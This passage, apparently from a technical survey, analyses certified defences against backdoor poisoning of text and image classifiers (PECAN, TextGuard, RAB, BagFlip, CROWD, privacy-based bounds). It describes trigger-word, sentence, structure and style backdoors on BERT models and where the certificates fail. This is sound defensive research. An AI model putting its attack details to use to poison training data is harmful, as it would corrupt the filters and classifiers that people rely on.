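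Suppose the test-time certificate succeeds for 70 of the 80 "negative" models in the earlier vote of 80 to 21. The other ten might change their answer when the trigger appears, so the worst case is 70 votes for "negative" and 31 for "positive". Each added example can change one more vote, and 19 of them would reduce the result to 51 to 50 at worst. The certificate therefore tolerates 19 added examples together with the trigger, compared with 29 when the trigger is ignored. If the attacker alters existing examples instead, it tolerates nine together with the trigger.

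The 51 remaining models were trained without any poisoned examples, and the trigger cannot change their answers. Together they guarantee that F(D', x') = F(D, x). Separate certificates for training and testing do not provide this joint guarantee. The sum counts each poisoned model and each model vulnerable to the trigger as a lost vote, so it accounts for both kinds of damage together.

PECAN also works for a defender who has only the poisoned data and the triggered input. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's proof relies on symmetry, meaning that if the attacker can turn x into x' within the limits, then changing x' back into x also stays within those limits. This holds when the attacker can make any kind of word edit, but not when the attacker can only insert words. In that case, the defender would have to certify each model against deletions from the received text.

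The experiments covered images and malware. The malware dataset, EMBER, has 600,000 training files, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training files and could disguise a malicious file by changing three features. Every defence in the table except the first and last could abstain when its certificate failed.

| Defence | Triggered malware accepted as harmless | Triggered malware caught | Triggered malware with no answer | Clean files answered correctly | Clean files with no answer |
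|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Partition vote only | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| Test-time certificate only | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 32.3% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |
| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% | – |

PECAN let through the least malware in this comparison, mainly because it abstained so often. It caught slightly less of the malware containing the trigger than the undefended model, and it abstained on more than half of the clean files. Without abstention, a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

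Altering 0.1% of the files counts as 1,200 changes. To certify a label against that many changes with 3,000 models, at least 2,700 must agree on the label and hold a test-time certificate for it. This is hard to achieve when each model learns from only about 200 files, so PECAN often declines to answer. In a test on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with an 8 × 8 patch as the trigger, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.5% to 0.9% but declined to answer for about 77% of the triggered images.

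No one appears to have published a test of PECAN on text with certificates for word edits. In principle, interval bounds could certify its models against synonym swaps, and random deletion could certify them against insertions and other edits. The closest later work, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, combines partition voting with Gaussian noise on the input, but only for images.

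Using random deletion here would take 505,000 model calls per text, 5,000 for each of the 101 models' certificates. The defender also has to allow for errors in the certificates. At 95% confidence each, about five of the 101 could be wrong on average, although raising each to roughly 99.95% would fix this and loosen the bounds only slightly. Interval bounds take much less computation for small networks. For larger image networks, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni estimate that certifying one image with a hundred models would take 42 minutes using a more precise verifier.

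The shortage of data would be harder to overcome. To withstand 58 added texts in HSOL, all 117 models, each trained on about 50 texts, would have to predict the same label, and each prediction would have to be certified against the trigger. HSOL texts average 14 words, so at a deletion rate of 90% each model would have to recognise toxic language from one or two words.

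## Certifying training by splitting the words among several models

Splitting the examples among several models works poorly for text because a typical backdoor attack poisons hundreds of examples, and each one can change one model's vote. But the poisoned texts often contain the same few trigger words. TextGuard (Pei et al.), the first certificate for text backdoors, therefore divides the vocabulary among the models instead of dividing the texts. Even if the attacker adds "cf" to every text in the dataset, the word reaches only one model.

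### Dividing the vocabulary

The defender chooses a number m and uses a hash function to assign every word to one of m groups. The hash depends only on the word, so "cf" goes to the same group wherever it appears in the training and test reviews.

The defender then cuts each text into m sub-texts, one per group, and sorts the words of each sub-text into a fixed order. Sorting removes any signal the attacker hid in the word order. The table shows one way to divide the review "this dull film wastes a good cast" into three groups, with the words in each group sorted alphabetically.

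| Group | Sub-text of the original review | Sub-text after the attacker adds "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cast this | cast cf this |
| 2 | dull wastes | dull wastes |
| 3 | a film good | a film good |

Every training sub-text keeps the label of the whole review. The defender trains one classifier on each group's sub-texts, with a fixed random seed. To label a new review, the defender splits it the same way, runs each classifier on its own sub-text and takes a majority vote. In this example, the third classifier might well answer "positive", because "good" is the only judgement in its sub-text.

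Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) had published the same idea for images and tables nine months earlier, in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*. Each of their models receives a fixed set of pixels or columns. On CIFAR-10, they certified 41% of test images against an attacker who could alter any 25 pixels of the test image and the same 25 pixels in all 50,000 training images.

The hash is necessary for text because a word, unlike a pixel, has no fixed position. If each of seven models received every seventh word, an attacker could reach all seven models by putting "cf" in different places in different reviews.

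### How many trigger words a vote can withstand

In a clean-label attack, a group that contains no trigger word has the same training sub-texts and labels as it would without the attack. Training on them with the same seed produces the same classifier. That classifier also receives the same sub-text of the test review, so its vote cannot change. A trigger of e distinct words can therefore change at most e votes, however many texts the attacker poisons.

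Each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two. The certified size of a text, meaning the largest trigger its vote is sure to withstand, is

(votes for the leading label - votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down.

Ties go to the label with the lower number, so the defender first subtracts one vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose seven classifiers vote six to one for "negative". The lead is five, so the certified size is 2. Two trigger words could reduce the vote to four to three, and a third could reverse it. A unanimous vote withstands three trigger words. For an odd number m of classifiers, the largest possible certified size is (m - 1)/2.

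For clean-label attacks, this proves the joint guarantee, F(D', x') = F(D, x). The trigger affects the same groups in training and in the test review, so the defender doesn't have to add separate losses for each. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise count a pixel only once if the attacker alters it in both the training images and the test image.

Pei and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the votes without an attack, which a defender with poisoned data cannot observe. But the same count can also start from the votes under attack. Suppose seven classifiers trained on poisoned data vote six to one for "negative" on a review containing a two-word trigger. At least five of them are the same classifiers that clean training would have produced, and they read the same sub-texts they would have read from the original review. At least four of those five voted "negative", which is a majority of the seven,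 so "negative" would also have won without the attack. The defender can calculate this certificate without the clean data or the original review.

The trigger size is the number of distinct trigger words across the whole dataset, not the number in each text. Repeating "cf" ten times in one review still gives a trigger size of one. But if the attacker inserts one word into each review, chosen from a list of four, the trigger size is four. BadWord, the simplest attack in the paper's experiments, uses the words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq". If those words fall into four different groups, seven classifiers cannot certify any text against BadWord.

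### Certifying a test set as a whole

Certifying each text separately allows for an attacker who corrupts different groups for different texts. But in a real attack, the training data contains one set of trigger words, which always fall into the same groups. Pei and colleagues use this constraint to certify more of a test set.

Suppose three classifiers label three reviews as follows.

| Review | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
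|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | wrong |
| B | wrong | correct | correct |
| C | correct | wrong | correct |

Each review gets the correct label by two votes to one, so a single trigger word could change any one of the labels, and the certified accuracy is zero. But a word in group 1 puts only A and C at risk, because B keeps its two correct votes from the other groups. Likewise, a word in group 2 leaves C safe, and a word in group 3 leaves A safe. Whichever group the word is in, at least one of the three reviews keeps its correct label, so the joint certified accuracy is 33%.

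For every choice of e groups, the full procedure assumes that all the classifiers in those groups give the most damaging answer and counts how many texts still get the correct label. The lowest count gives the certified accuracy. With seven groups and two trigger words, there are 21 choices to check. On HSOL, the toxic-language dataset, the procedure raised certified accuracy against a two-word trigger from 33.3% to 40.0% in the clean-label setting.

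The joint figure doesn't show which texts are safe. It also depends on the attacker adding no other words at test time. An attacker who adds "cf" plus a different ordinary word to each review could corrupt different groups in different reviews. The certificates for individual texts still hold if the defender counts the extra words.

### Results on three datasets

Pei and colleagues used BERT for all the classifiers and trained each for five epochs. The first table gives the joint certified accuracy of three classifiers against a one-word trigger in a mixed-label attack.

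| Dataset | 1% of training texts poisoned | 10% poisoned | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 39.0% | 36.2% | 2.3 minutes |
| HSOL, toxic language | 62.3% | 60.1% | 1.9 minutes |
| AG's News, topics | 75.9% | 75.0% | 17.9 minutes |

TextGuard does much better than Levine and Feizi's partition ensembles and uses far fewer models, because the number of models it needs depends on the number of trigger words. Still, almost two thirds of the negative film reviews have no certificate against even one trigger word.

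More classifiers can withstand longer triggers. The second table gives the results for seven classifiers on HSOL.

| Attack | No trigger | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, any poisoning rate | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| Mixed-label, 10% poisoned | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| Mixed-label, 20% poisoned | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| Mixed-label, 30% poisoned | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

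The certified accuracy is zero by construction against triggers of four or more words. On texts containing a one-word trigger, an undefended classifier was only about 0.1% accurate, far worse than the defended one.

Raising the limit on trigger words requires more classifiers, so each one gets a shorter sub-text. HSOL texts average 14 words, so each of the seven classifiers gets about two. AG's News articles average 38 words, and Pei and colleagues also tried nine classifiers on them, which raises the limit to four trigger words and gives each classifier about four words per article. If a text has only four words, at least three of seven classifiers get none.

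These percentages cover only test texts whose true label differs from the attacker's target. For SST-2, these are negative reviews that an attacker wants the classifier to mark as positive. A classifier that labeled every review negative would score 100% on this measure, so the figures need to be read alongside accuracy on positive reviews. For HSOL, the target label is "toxic", so the certificates apply to harmless messages that an attacker wants flagged. They don't measure how many toxic messages a trigger could get past the filter.

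AG's News has four topics, so it might also benefit from a different voting rule. Hammoudeh and Lowd hold a run-off between the two labels with the most votes, in which each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Votes for the other labels then count towards the certificate too. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the run-off raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13. It makes no difference with only two labels, as in SST-2 and HSOL.

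### Wrong labels reach every classifier

The theorem is weaker for mixed-label attacks. A trigger word affects only one group, but when the attacker relabels a negative review as positive, every sub-text of that review gets the false label, so the mistake enters the training data of all seven classifiers.

This is why Pei and colleagues keep the flipped labels in the reference dataset for mixed-label attacks. The proof limits the effect of adding the trigger words. Any harm from the labels cancels out because it appears on both sides of the equation.

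That harm is large. In the second table, accuracy without any trigger falls from 82.9% with correct labels to 39.0% with 30% of the training texts poisoned. Although the theorem still holds at that poisoning rate, an attacker who wants harmless messages flagged as toxic has succeeded with most of them without a trigger.

The certified accuracy also depends on which labels the attacker flips. Pei and colleagues chose texts at random and relabelled them with the target class. An attacker could instead relabel the negative reviews that contain "dull", which might do more damage. The theorem would still apply, but the reference dataset and the certified accuracy would be different. The reported mixed-label figures are therefore not lower bounds for every attack at the stated poisoning rate.

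The paper responds that the method remains effective however the attacker selects the texts. This is true of the trigger, which can appear in any number of texts without reaching another group, but not of the false labels. The problem doesn't arise for clean-label attacks, because the reference dataset is the clean one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd assume correct labels in their main theorem and acknowledge that one flipped label could, in the worst case, change every model's vote. They propose two remedies:

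- The defender can divide the examples as well as the features, so that each label reaches only one model.
- The defender can divide only the labels and let each model learn from the remaining examples without them.

In both cases, half the lead then limits the total number of altered features and flipped labels.

For text, these remedies leave each model with too little data, the same problem that limits partition ensembles. Withstanding one trigger word and 58 flipped labels (1% of the training set) in HSOL takes at least 119 models. With the first remedy, each model would get about 49 texts, and only about six of those would contain any word from its group. The second would give each model more text to learn from but still only about 49 labels, and the words would still be divided among 119 models.

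### The version tested against attacks has no proof

TextGuard also performed well against actual attacks. In one clean-label test on SST-2, an attack that inserted the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" succeeded 17.5% of the time against TextGuard and at least 97% of the time against five other defences. But this result comes from a modified TextGuard that differs from the certified version in two ways.

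The first change keeps the words of each training sub-text in their original order and gives every classifier the whole test review. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the change removes the guarantee. They expect the trigger in the test review not to affect a classifier trained without it. That is plausible for "cf", but a proof would have to rule out any effect on the classifier's answer.

The second change divides only possible trigger words among the classifiers and gives all other words to every classifier. To find possible triggers, the defender trains an ordinary classifier on the possibly poisoned data and measures how much deleting each word changes the classifier's internal representation of a text. A word counts as a possible trigger if it is among the five most influential words in enough texts (the threshold is 10 or 20). This change also invalidates the proof, because a trigger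 word that the search misses goes to every classifier, and the attacker's poison can influence which words the search finds.

An ablation on HSOL shows how much the first change contributes. The figures are attack success rates for seven classifiers when a mixed-label attack poisons 10% of the data.

| Attack | No defence | Both changes | Second change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word from a list of four | 99.8% | 12.1% | 22.0% |
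| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 10.4% | 78.3% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 44.2% | 87.4% |

Without the first change, accuracy on clean texts also falls from about 91% to 82%. The low attack success rates for sentence and structure triggers therefore depend mainly on the step that invalidates the proof. Nine classifiers can withstand at most four trigger words, so even the certified version could not guarantee anything against the inserted five-word sentence if each word fell into a different group.

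The attack's 100% success rate against ONION in the SST-2 test doesn't measure how well ONION works in its usual role, which is filtering suspicious words out of the test input. To compare the defences fairly, Pei and colleagues applied all of them only during training, so ONION had to filter the training texts instead.

The paper also compares certified accuracy on HSOL with accuracy under a mixed-label attack. With one, two and three trigger words, certified accuracy was 56%, 32% and 12%, while accuracy under attack was 93%, 83% and 77%. Pei and colleagues interpret the difference as the gap between a lower bound and the result of a particular attack. But they certified the classifiers with sorted sub-texts and attacked the modified version, so the true accuracy of either one could lie outside the range between the two figures.

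The attack in that comparison was designed to target TextGuard. The attacker knew how the words were grouped and chose three trigger words from different groups, which raised the success rate from 9.7% to 23.2%. The theorem already accounts for this, so the defender doesn't need to keep the hash function secret.

### Rewritten sentences exceed the limit

Pei and colleagues say the certificate covers triggers based on sentence structure. Their threat model lets the attacker reorder a text's words freely and insert words from a fixed set. Sorting the words undoes any reordering, so the certificate has to account only for the inserted words.

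Real structural attacks also remove words and replace them with others. The paper's example turns "the film is full of charm" into "When it comes to this film, it is full of charm", which adds "when", "it", "comes", "to" and "this" and removes "the". Removing a word changes only that word's group, so the proof would extend to deleting words that belong to a fixed set. But the set in this example has six words, not counting the comma, and certifying against six words takes at least 13 classifiers.

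Paraphrasing removes and adds different words in different sentences. In one SST-2 example, the paraphrasing model turned "drags along in a dazed and enervated, drenched-in-the-past numbness" into "as it turns out in a dazed and enermal way, it's a long numbness". Across hundreds of poisoned reviews, these rewrites can affect words in every group, in which case the theorem offers no protection.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are more complicated than the ones they certify against, but argue that dividing the words still breaks up the pattern and that the vote corrects some of the remaining errors. In the "numbness" example, most of the words that mark the structure fell into one of the three groups, and the classifiers for the other two groups outvoted that group's classifier. Across the three datasets, the modified version reduced the success rate of structural triggers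 to between 18% and 44%, but on HSOL the rate rose to about 60% when the attacker poisoned 20% or 30% of the data.

Style triggers are even harder to defend against, because almost any word can convey a style. They succeeded against the modified version 68% of the time on SST-2, and Pei and colleagues say their method cannot fully solve this problem.

### The cost of ignoring word order

A classifier certified against any reordering must give the same label to "good, not bad" and "bad, not good". This follows from the threat model, so better training cannot change it. Dividing the words makes negation even harder to handle, because "not" and "good" may end up in different groups.

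*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes TextGuard's low accuracy on clean texts to the hashing step, which breaks up both syntax and meaning. The paper proposes a rival defence that did better than TextGuard in almost every comparison across three datasets.

The criticism is sound, but the size of the drawback depends on the number of classifiers, because each added classifier shortens TextGuard's sub-texts. The comparison used the same number of classifiers for both methods. The original certified experiments used three to nine.

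Pei and colleagues had already conceded that their method loses context and may be less suitable for tasks such as question answering. To show that it still captures some relations between words, they compared it with a classifier that uses only word counts. TextGuard scored 89.3% on SST-2, against 80.7% for the word-count classifier, and correctly labelled "not a bad journey at all" as positive. But they again tested the modified version, which classifies the whole review with its words in order, so the comparison doesn't show that the certified version captures these relations.

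### Shared pretrained weights

All the classifiers start from the same downloaded copy of BERT, and the certificate does not cover tampering with its weights. Such tampering would affect every classifier, regardless of how the defender divides the words.

Some protection remains if the weights contain a backdoor triggered by "cf". Adding that word to a review changes only one group's sub-text, so the proof still limits its effect. The proof cannot limit errors that the weights cause on reviews the attacker leaves alone. Pei and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison only the training data and leave certificates against poisoned models to future work.

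## Certifying training by adding randomness to it

Partition ensembles and TextGuard limit how many models the poison can reach. Another approach lets the poison reach any model but masks it with random noise. The defender trains many models, each on a different randomly altered copy of the training data, and the models vote on randomly altered copies of the test input. This extends randomized smoothing from the test input to the training data.

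Researchers developed the approach for images. It works for text only if the noise can obscure the kind of trigger the attacker uses. For example, noise that replaces words with synonyms cannot obscure an inserted trigger such as "cf".

### Smoothing both inputs

The defender treats training and prediction as one function F(D, x) of the dataset D and the text x. Test-time smoothing randomizes only x, while this method also randomizes D, so each run trains a new model whose prediction counts as one vote.

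The proof depends on how well the noise hides the attack. Suppose someone sees one noisy dataset and one noisy review and has to guess whether they came from the clean pair, (D, x), or the attacked pair, (D', x'). If the attack changed the vote a lot, they could guess well from the predicted label alone. So if nobody can guess much better than chance, the vote cannot change much, whatever kind of model the defender trains.

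Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, turned this argument into a precise condition. A wrong guess is either a false alarm, which calls a clean pair attacked, or a miss, which calls an attacked pair clean. Let β(a) be the lowest possible miss rate for a false-alarm rate of at most a. Suppose the leading label's vote share on the clean pair is at least p_A and the runner-up's is at most p_B. The leading label then also wins on the attacked pair if

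β(1 - p_A) + β(p_B) > 1.

To see why, suppose we guess "attacked" whenever a run produces any label but the leading one. The false-alarm rate is at most 1 - p_A. The misses are the attacked runs that still produce the leading label, so that label's share of attacked runs is at least β(1 - p_A). By the same argument, guessing "attacked" whenever a run produces the runner-up shows that the runner-up's share is at most 1 - β(p_B). The condition holds when the leading label's minimum share is above the runner-up's maximum share.

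If there is no attack, β(a) is 1 - a and the condition reduces to p_A > p_B. If the noisy copies of the clean pair never coincide with those of the attacked pair, a guesser can always tell which pair a copy came from, so β is zero everywhere and the condition fails even for a unanimous vote.

### Noise on every training image

RAB adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Suppose the attacker adds the same pattern to r images, and let ‖δ‖ be the pattern's size, measured as a distance between pixel values. The certificate holds if

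‖δ‖ < σ / (2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certificate covers a pattern of size 0.64 in one image, or of size 0.1 in 41 images. Covering a hundred times as many images takes ten times as much noise.

RAB's guarantee is a training certificate, F(D', x') = F(D, x'), because it compares two models on the same triggered image. The underlying theorem could also cover a change to the test input, but RAB does not use it that way. The reference dataset D keeps any labels the attacker flipped, as in TextGuard's mixed-label setting.

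Models trained on noisy images do poorly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues add noise to every test image. Each model has its own fixed noise pattern, generated from a hash of its weights. Since the pattern depends only on the model, the proof can treat it as part of the model. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten categories, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

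The table shows results for a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1, which changes the pixel by a tenth of its range. The last two columns cover only test images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinary model.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy on clean images, ordinary → RAB | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% → 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% → 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
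| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% → 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid the need to train so many models. They label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, and Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the smoothed vote exactly. On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, certified accuracy was between 33% and 42%. Spambase is the closest RAB comes to text, but it represents each email as 57 numbers. The trigger shifts those numbers slightly, so the certificate does not measure how many words an attacker can insert.

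### Random subsets with random flips

Under RAB, every model trains on every poisoned example, so the certificate shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines noise with bagging, which keeps most of the poisoned examples out of each model's training sample. It then randomly changes some features of the sampled examples and the test input, which can hide the attacker's changes in any poisoned examples that remain. It can also randomly flip the sampled examples' labels.

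Suppose each pixel is black or white and keeps its colour with probability 0.8. A pixel that the attacker has turned from black to white looks white in 80% of noisy copies and black in 20%. These percentages would be reversed for the original pixel, so the two distributions overlap by 40%. Plain bagging counts every sample that contains a poisoned image as lost, but BagFlip can use this overlap.

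BagFlip certifies the joint guarantee, F(D', x') = F(D, x), against an attacker who may change up to s features in each of r training examples and up to s features of the test input. In a broader version, the attacker may also change the labels of the poisoned examples.

On a version of MNIST with only zeros and ones, BagFlip certified 96.5% of test images when the attacker could change one pixel in 1.5% of the training images and one in the test image. When the attacker could change 3% of the training images, it certified 84.6%. RAB certified none at either rate. BagFlip's results were much weaker on harder data. On two classes of CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 29.2% with 0.2% of the images poisoned, and on all ten classes the certified radius was almost zero.

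BagFlip's advantage over plain bagging also disappears if the attacker can change many features. In tests on MNIST without a trigger, BagFlip certified 46.2% of images against an attacker who changed one pixel in each of 1% of the training images, while plain bagging certified none. Plain bagging did better once the attacker could change eight pixels per image. Training 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor with either method, and BagFlip needed two more hours to prepare a table of certified radii.

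BagFlip needs a fixed list of features, so a text version would have to describe each review by which vocabulary words it contains. Inserting "cf" would then change one feature. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, flipping even 1% of the features would add about 500 random words to a 20-word review.

### Synonym noise on poisoned text

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) applies smoothing to text backdoors. It adds noise by replacing words in the training and test texts with random synonyms, as SAFER does for test texts. It builds each word's synonym pool from word vectors and is designed to favour close synonyms.

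To choose a replacement, CROWD fits a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, to the candidates' similarity scores. It then draws a number for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest number. If all the numbers come from this same distribution, as the description suggests, every candidate is equally likely to be picked and the noise is the same as SAFER's.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only the top layer of BERT and tested four kinds of trigger. Without a defence, the classifier was 91.1% accurate on clean SST-2 sentences. The table shows their other results for SST-2.

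| Trigger | Training texts poisoned | Attack success rate, no defence → CROWD | Accuracy on clean texts with CROWD | Reported certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 10% | 100% → 6.1% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 1% | 100% → 15.5% | 84.5% | 80.3% |
| Sentence structure | 10% | 86.1% → 20.6% | 87.6% | 72.9% |
| Style | 10% | 88.0% → 24.4% | 83.8% | 79.5% |

These would be remarkable certificates. At the same 10% poisoning rate, TextGuard certified only 36.2% of SST-2 texts against a single trigger word.

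### Why the proof does not cover these triggers

CROWD's main theorem restates the RAB condition for text, with synonym swaps in place of Gaussian noise. The condition requires that noisy copies of the clean data at least sometimes match noisy copies of the attacked data.

Swapping synonyms never changes the number of words, so noisy copies of "this film is dull" always have four words and noisy copies of "this cf film is dull" always have five. The two sentences can therefore never produce the same text, and the same is true of each poisoned training sentence and its clean version. Because counting words is enough to tell the clean pair from the attacked pair, β is zero. For an inserted word or sentence, the theorem's inequality therefore becomes 0 + 0 > 1, which no vote share can satisfy.

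Structure and style triggers pose the same problem, because synonym swaps cannot move a clause to the front of a sentence or undo a paraphrase that adds and removes words. Noisy copies of the original and attacked sentences can coincide only if the two sentences have the same length and the words at each position share a possible replacement.

A backdoor could meet these requirements by using particular synonyms as its trigger, but the certificate would cover very little poison. Suppose the synonym pools of the original and substituted words overlap by 95%. The noise hides one swap with probability 0.95, but it has to hide every swap in the training set and the test text at once. With 14 swaps, the probability is 0.95^14 = 0.49, too low to certify even a unanimous vote. Poisoning 10% of SST-2 would take at least 692 swaps.

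The reported certified accuracy must therefore measure something else, most likely a test-time certificate like SAFER's, calculated on triggered texts. Sun and colleagues allow every word in a text to change to a synonym and compare their figures directly with SAFER's. If so, 88.6% is the share of triggered texts that the poisoned model labels correctly and would still label correctly after any synonym swaps. This figure gives no information about the label a clean model would give, or about the label of the review without "cf".

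For style triggers on SST-2, the paper's certified accuracy and attack success rate add up to 103.8%. Their sum can't exceed 100% on any one set of triggered texts, because a correctly labelled text does not have the attacker's label, so the two figures must come from different sets of texts or contain an error. The paper also gives two certified accuracies for inserted words on SST-2 at the same poisoning rate, 88.6% and 82.9%.

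TextGuard offered certified robustness against text backdoors the year before Sun and colleagues presented their work as the first to do so, and its certificate does cover inserted words. CROWD's low attack success rates are still evidence that it works in practice against the attacks they tried.

Random deletion would avoid the mismatch in length, since it can remove "cf" from both the training reviews and the test review. But if every model trains on the whole dataset, the noise has to remove every copy of the trigger. At a deletion rate of 90%, the probability of removing them all is 0.53 for six copies and 0.48 for seven. The certificate could cover at most five poisoned reviews plus the test review, so deletion has to be combined with a method that keeps most of the poisoned reviews out of each model's training data.

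### Combining noise through privacy profiles

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* provides a general way to combine different kinds of randomness, based on differential privacy. This standard for analysing personal data requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. A certificate against poisoning needs the same property, with poisoned examples in place of personal records.

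The definition allows two kinds of change, a factor c and a slack δ. For every set of results B, it requires that

probability of B on the clean input ≤ c × probability of B on the attacked input + δ.

Privacy researchers usually write the factor as e^ε. A larger factor needs less slack. A procedure's privacy profile gives, for each factor, the smallest slack that works for every permitted attack.

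Suppose the label is "negative" in 80% of runs on the clean input and 70% of runs on the attacked input. With a factor of 1, the slack has to be 0.80 - 0.70 = 0.10. With a factor of 1.1, it is 0.80 - 1.1 × 0.70 = 0.03, and with a factor of 1.2 it is zero.

The slack at a factor of 1 is the largest possible shift in a vote share, which the masking and deletion certificates also use. If the defender knows only this value, the leading label's lead must be more than twice the slack. Other factors can give a better certificate. By the definition, the leading label's share on the attacked input is at least (p_A - δ) / c, so the defender can try every factor c and keep the highest lower bound. A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the runner-up's share.

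The main advantage is that profiles can be combined. The defender calculates one profile for the training procedure and another for the noise on the test input, and standard privacy software merges them numerically into a profile for the whole pipeline. The defender can also use profiles that privacy researchers have already worked out for common training methods.

One of these methods is DP-SGD, a private form of ordinary neural network training. At each step it picks a random batch of examples, limits how far any one of them can move the weights, and adds Gaussian noise. The experiments applied it to ResNet18, a pretrained image network, with batches averaging 128 images and noise three times as large as one example's maximum effect.

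A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 shows how many poisoned images this method can withstand. Each image has a 0.256% chance of entering a batch, so on average it moves a step by at most 0.00256 units, against noise of 3 units. Eight passes through the data take about 3,125 steps, and the effect relative to the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so each poisoned image contributes about 0.048 standard deviations in total. A vote of 90% to 10% can withstand a shift of 1.28 standard deviations, which is about 26 added or removed images out of 50,000. With the same vote, 100 partition models would withstand 39, but each would train on only 500 images, whereas each DP-SGD model can use all 50,000.

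The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. For poisoning without a trigger, they compared the new analysis of DP-SGD with both partition voting and an earlier privacy-based certificate. The new analysis certified more than the earlier certificate, which also did not account for the greater effect of changing many examples at once. In joint attacks, the attacker could also alter the test image within a fixed distance. Certifying DP-SGD still takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to train many models to estimate the vote shares.

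### A worked example for text

The same framework has a simple rule for adding test-time noise to a partition ensemble. If R of N models may have poisoned data, and the trigger can shift the vote share of an unpoisoned model by at most t, the total shift is at most

R/N + (1 - R/N) × t.

No one appears to have tested this rule on text, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the defender trains 100 models on separate parts of a review dataset, and the attacker adds ten poisoned reviews. Each vote is a randomly chosen model's prediction on a copy of the test review with 90% of its words deleted.

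The poison reaches at most ten of the 100 models, which can shift the vote shares by up to 0.1. For the other 90 models, "cf" remains in only 10% of the copies, which adds up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.19, so the leading label must be ahead by more than 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, for example with 70% of the votes to 30%.

| Words inserted in the test review | Shift from the trigger alone | Total shift with ten poisoned reviews | Lead required |
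|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.190 | over 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.271 | over 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.344 | over 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.410 | over 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.469 | over 0.937 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.522 | impossible |

These leads use only a factor of 1. If the attacker can only insert words and the defender certifies the review as received, other factors lower the required lead. As with test-time deletion, "cf" is already missing from 90% of the copies, so removing it can raise the rival's share among the 90 unpoisoned models by a factor of at most 1/0.9. If the rival has 35% of the votes under attack, its share without the attack would be at most 0.35/0.9 + 0.1 = 49%, still a minority. The required lead falls from 0.38 to 0.28, and for three inserted words it falls from 0.688 to 0.417.

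This approach takes far less computation than PECAN with random deletion, because the defender certifies a single vote instead of every model. About 5,000 random pairings of a model and a copy are enough to estimate that vote.

The limit on poisoned examples is the same as for any partition ensemble. Ten poisoned texts are less than 0.2% of HSOL, and poisoning 1% of the dataset could overturn any majority vote among the 100 models.

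### Limiting several kinds of change at once

Counting poisoned examples ignores how much the attacker changed each one. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set four separate limits:

- the number of training examples the attacker may alter,
- the size of the change to each example's features,
- the size of the change to each label,
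- the size of the change to the test input.

The attacker can alter examples but not add or remove them. The defender trains each model on a random sample of the data and can add noise to the training features and labels and to the test input.

An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome, applies a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the results. One choice of f gives the largest shift in a vote share, and another gives the hockey-stick divergence, which provides the values in a privacy profile.

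Rose and Oprea first calculate how far the permitted attack can move the distribution of noisy data. They then search for the worst vote shares within that distance. The search is quick because it involves only three numbers: the shares of the leading label, the runner-up, and all other labels combined. If the leading label is still ahead in the worst case, the certificate holds.

The number of possible training samples is enormous, but the calculation depends only on how many poisoned examples each one contains. Suppose the attacker alters 0.5% of the images and each model draws 100 at random. About 60.6% of the samples contain no poisoned images, 30.4% contain one and 7.6% contain two. If the attacker can move each image by at most one standard deviation of the noise, one poisoned image in the sample shifts the vote by at most 0.383, and two shift it by at most 0.521. Averaged over all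 samples, the shift is at most 0.165, compared with 0.394 for bagging without noise.

Adding a trigger of the same size to the test image raises the shift to 0.447, so the leading label would need a lead of almost 0.9. Most of the increase comes from samples without poison, because the trigger is in the test image whatever the sample contains. Other divergences can lower the required lead.

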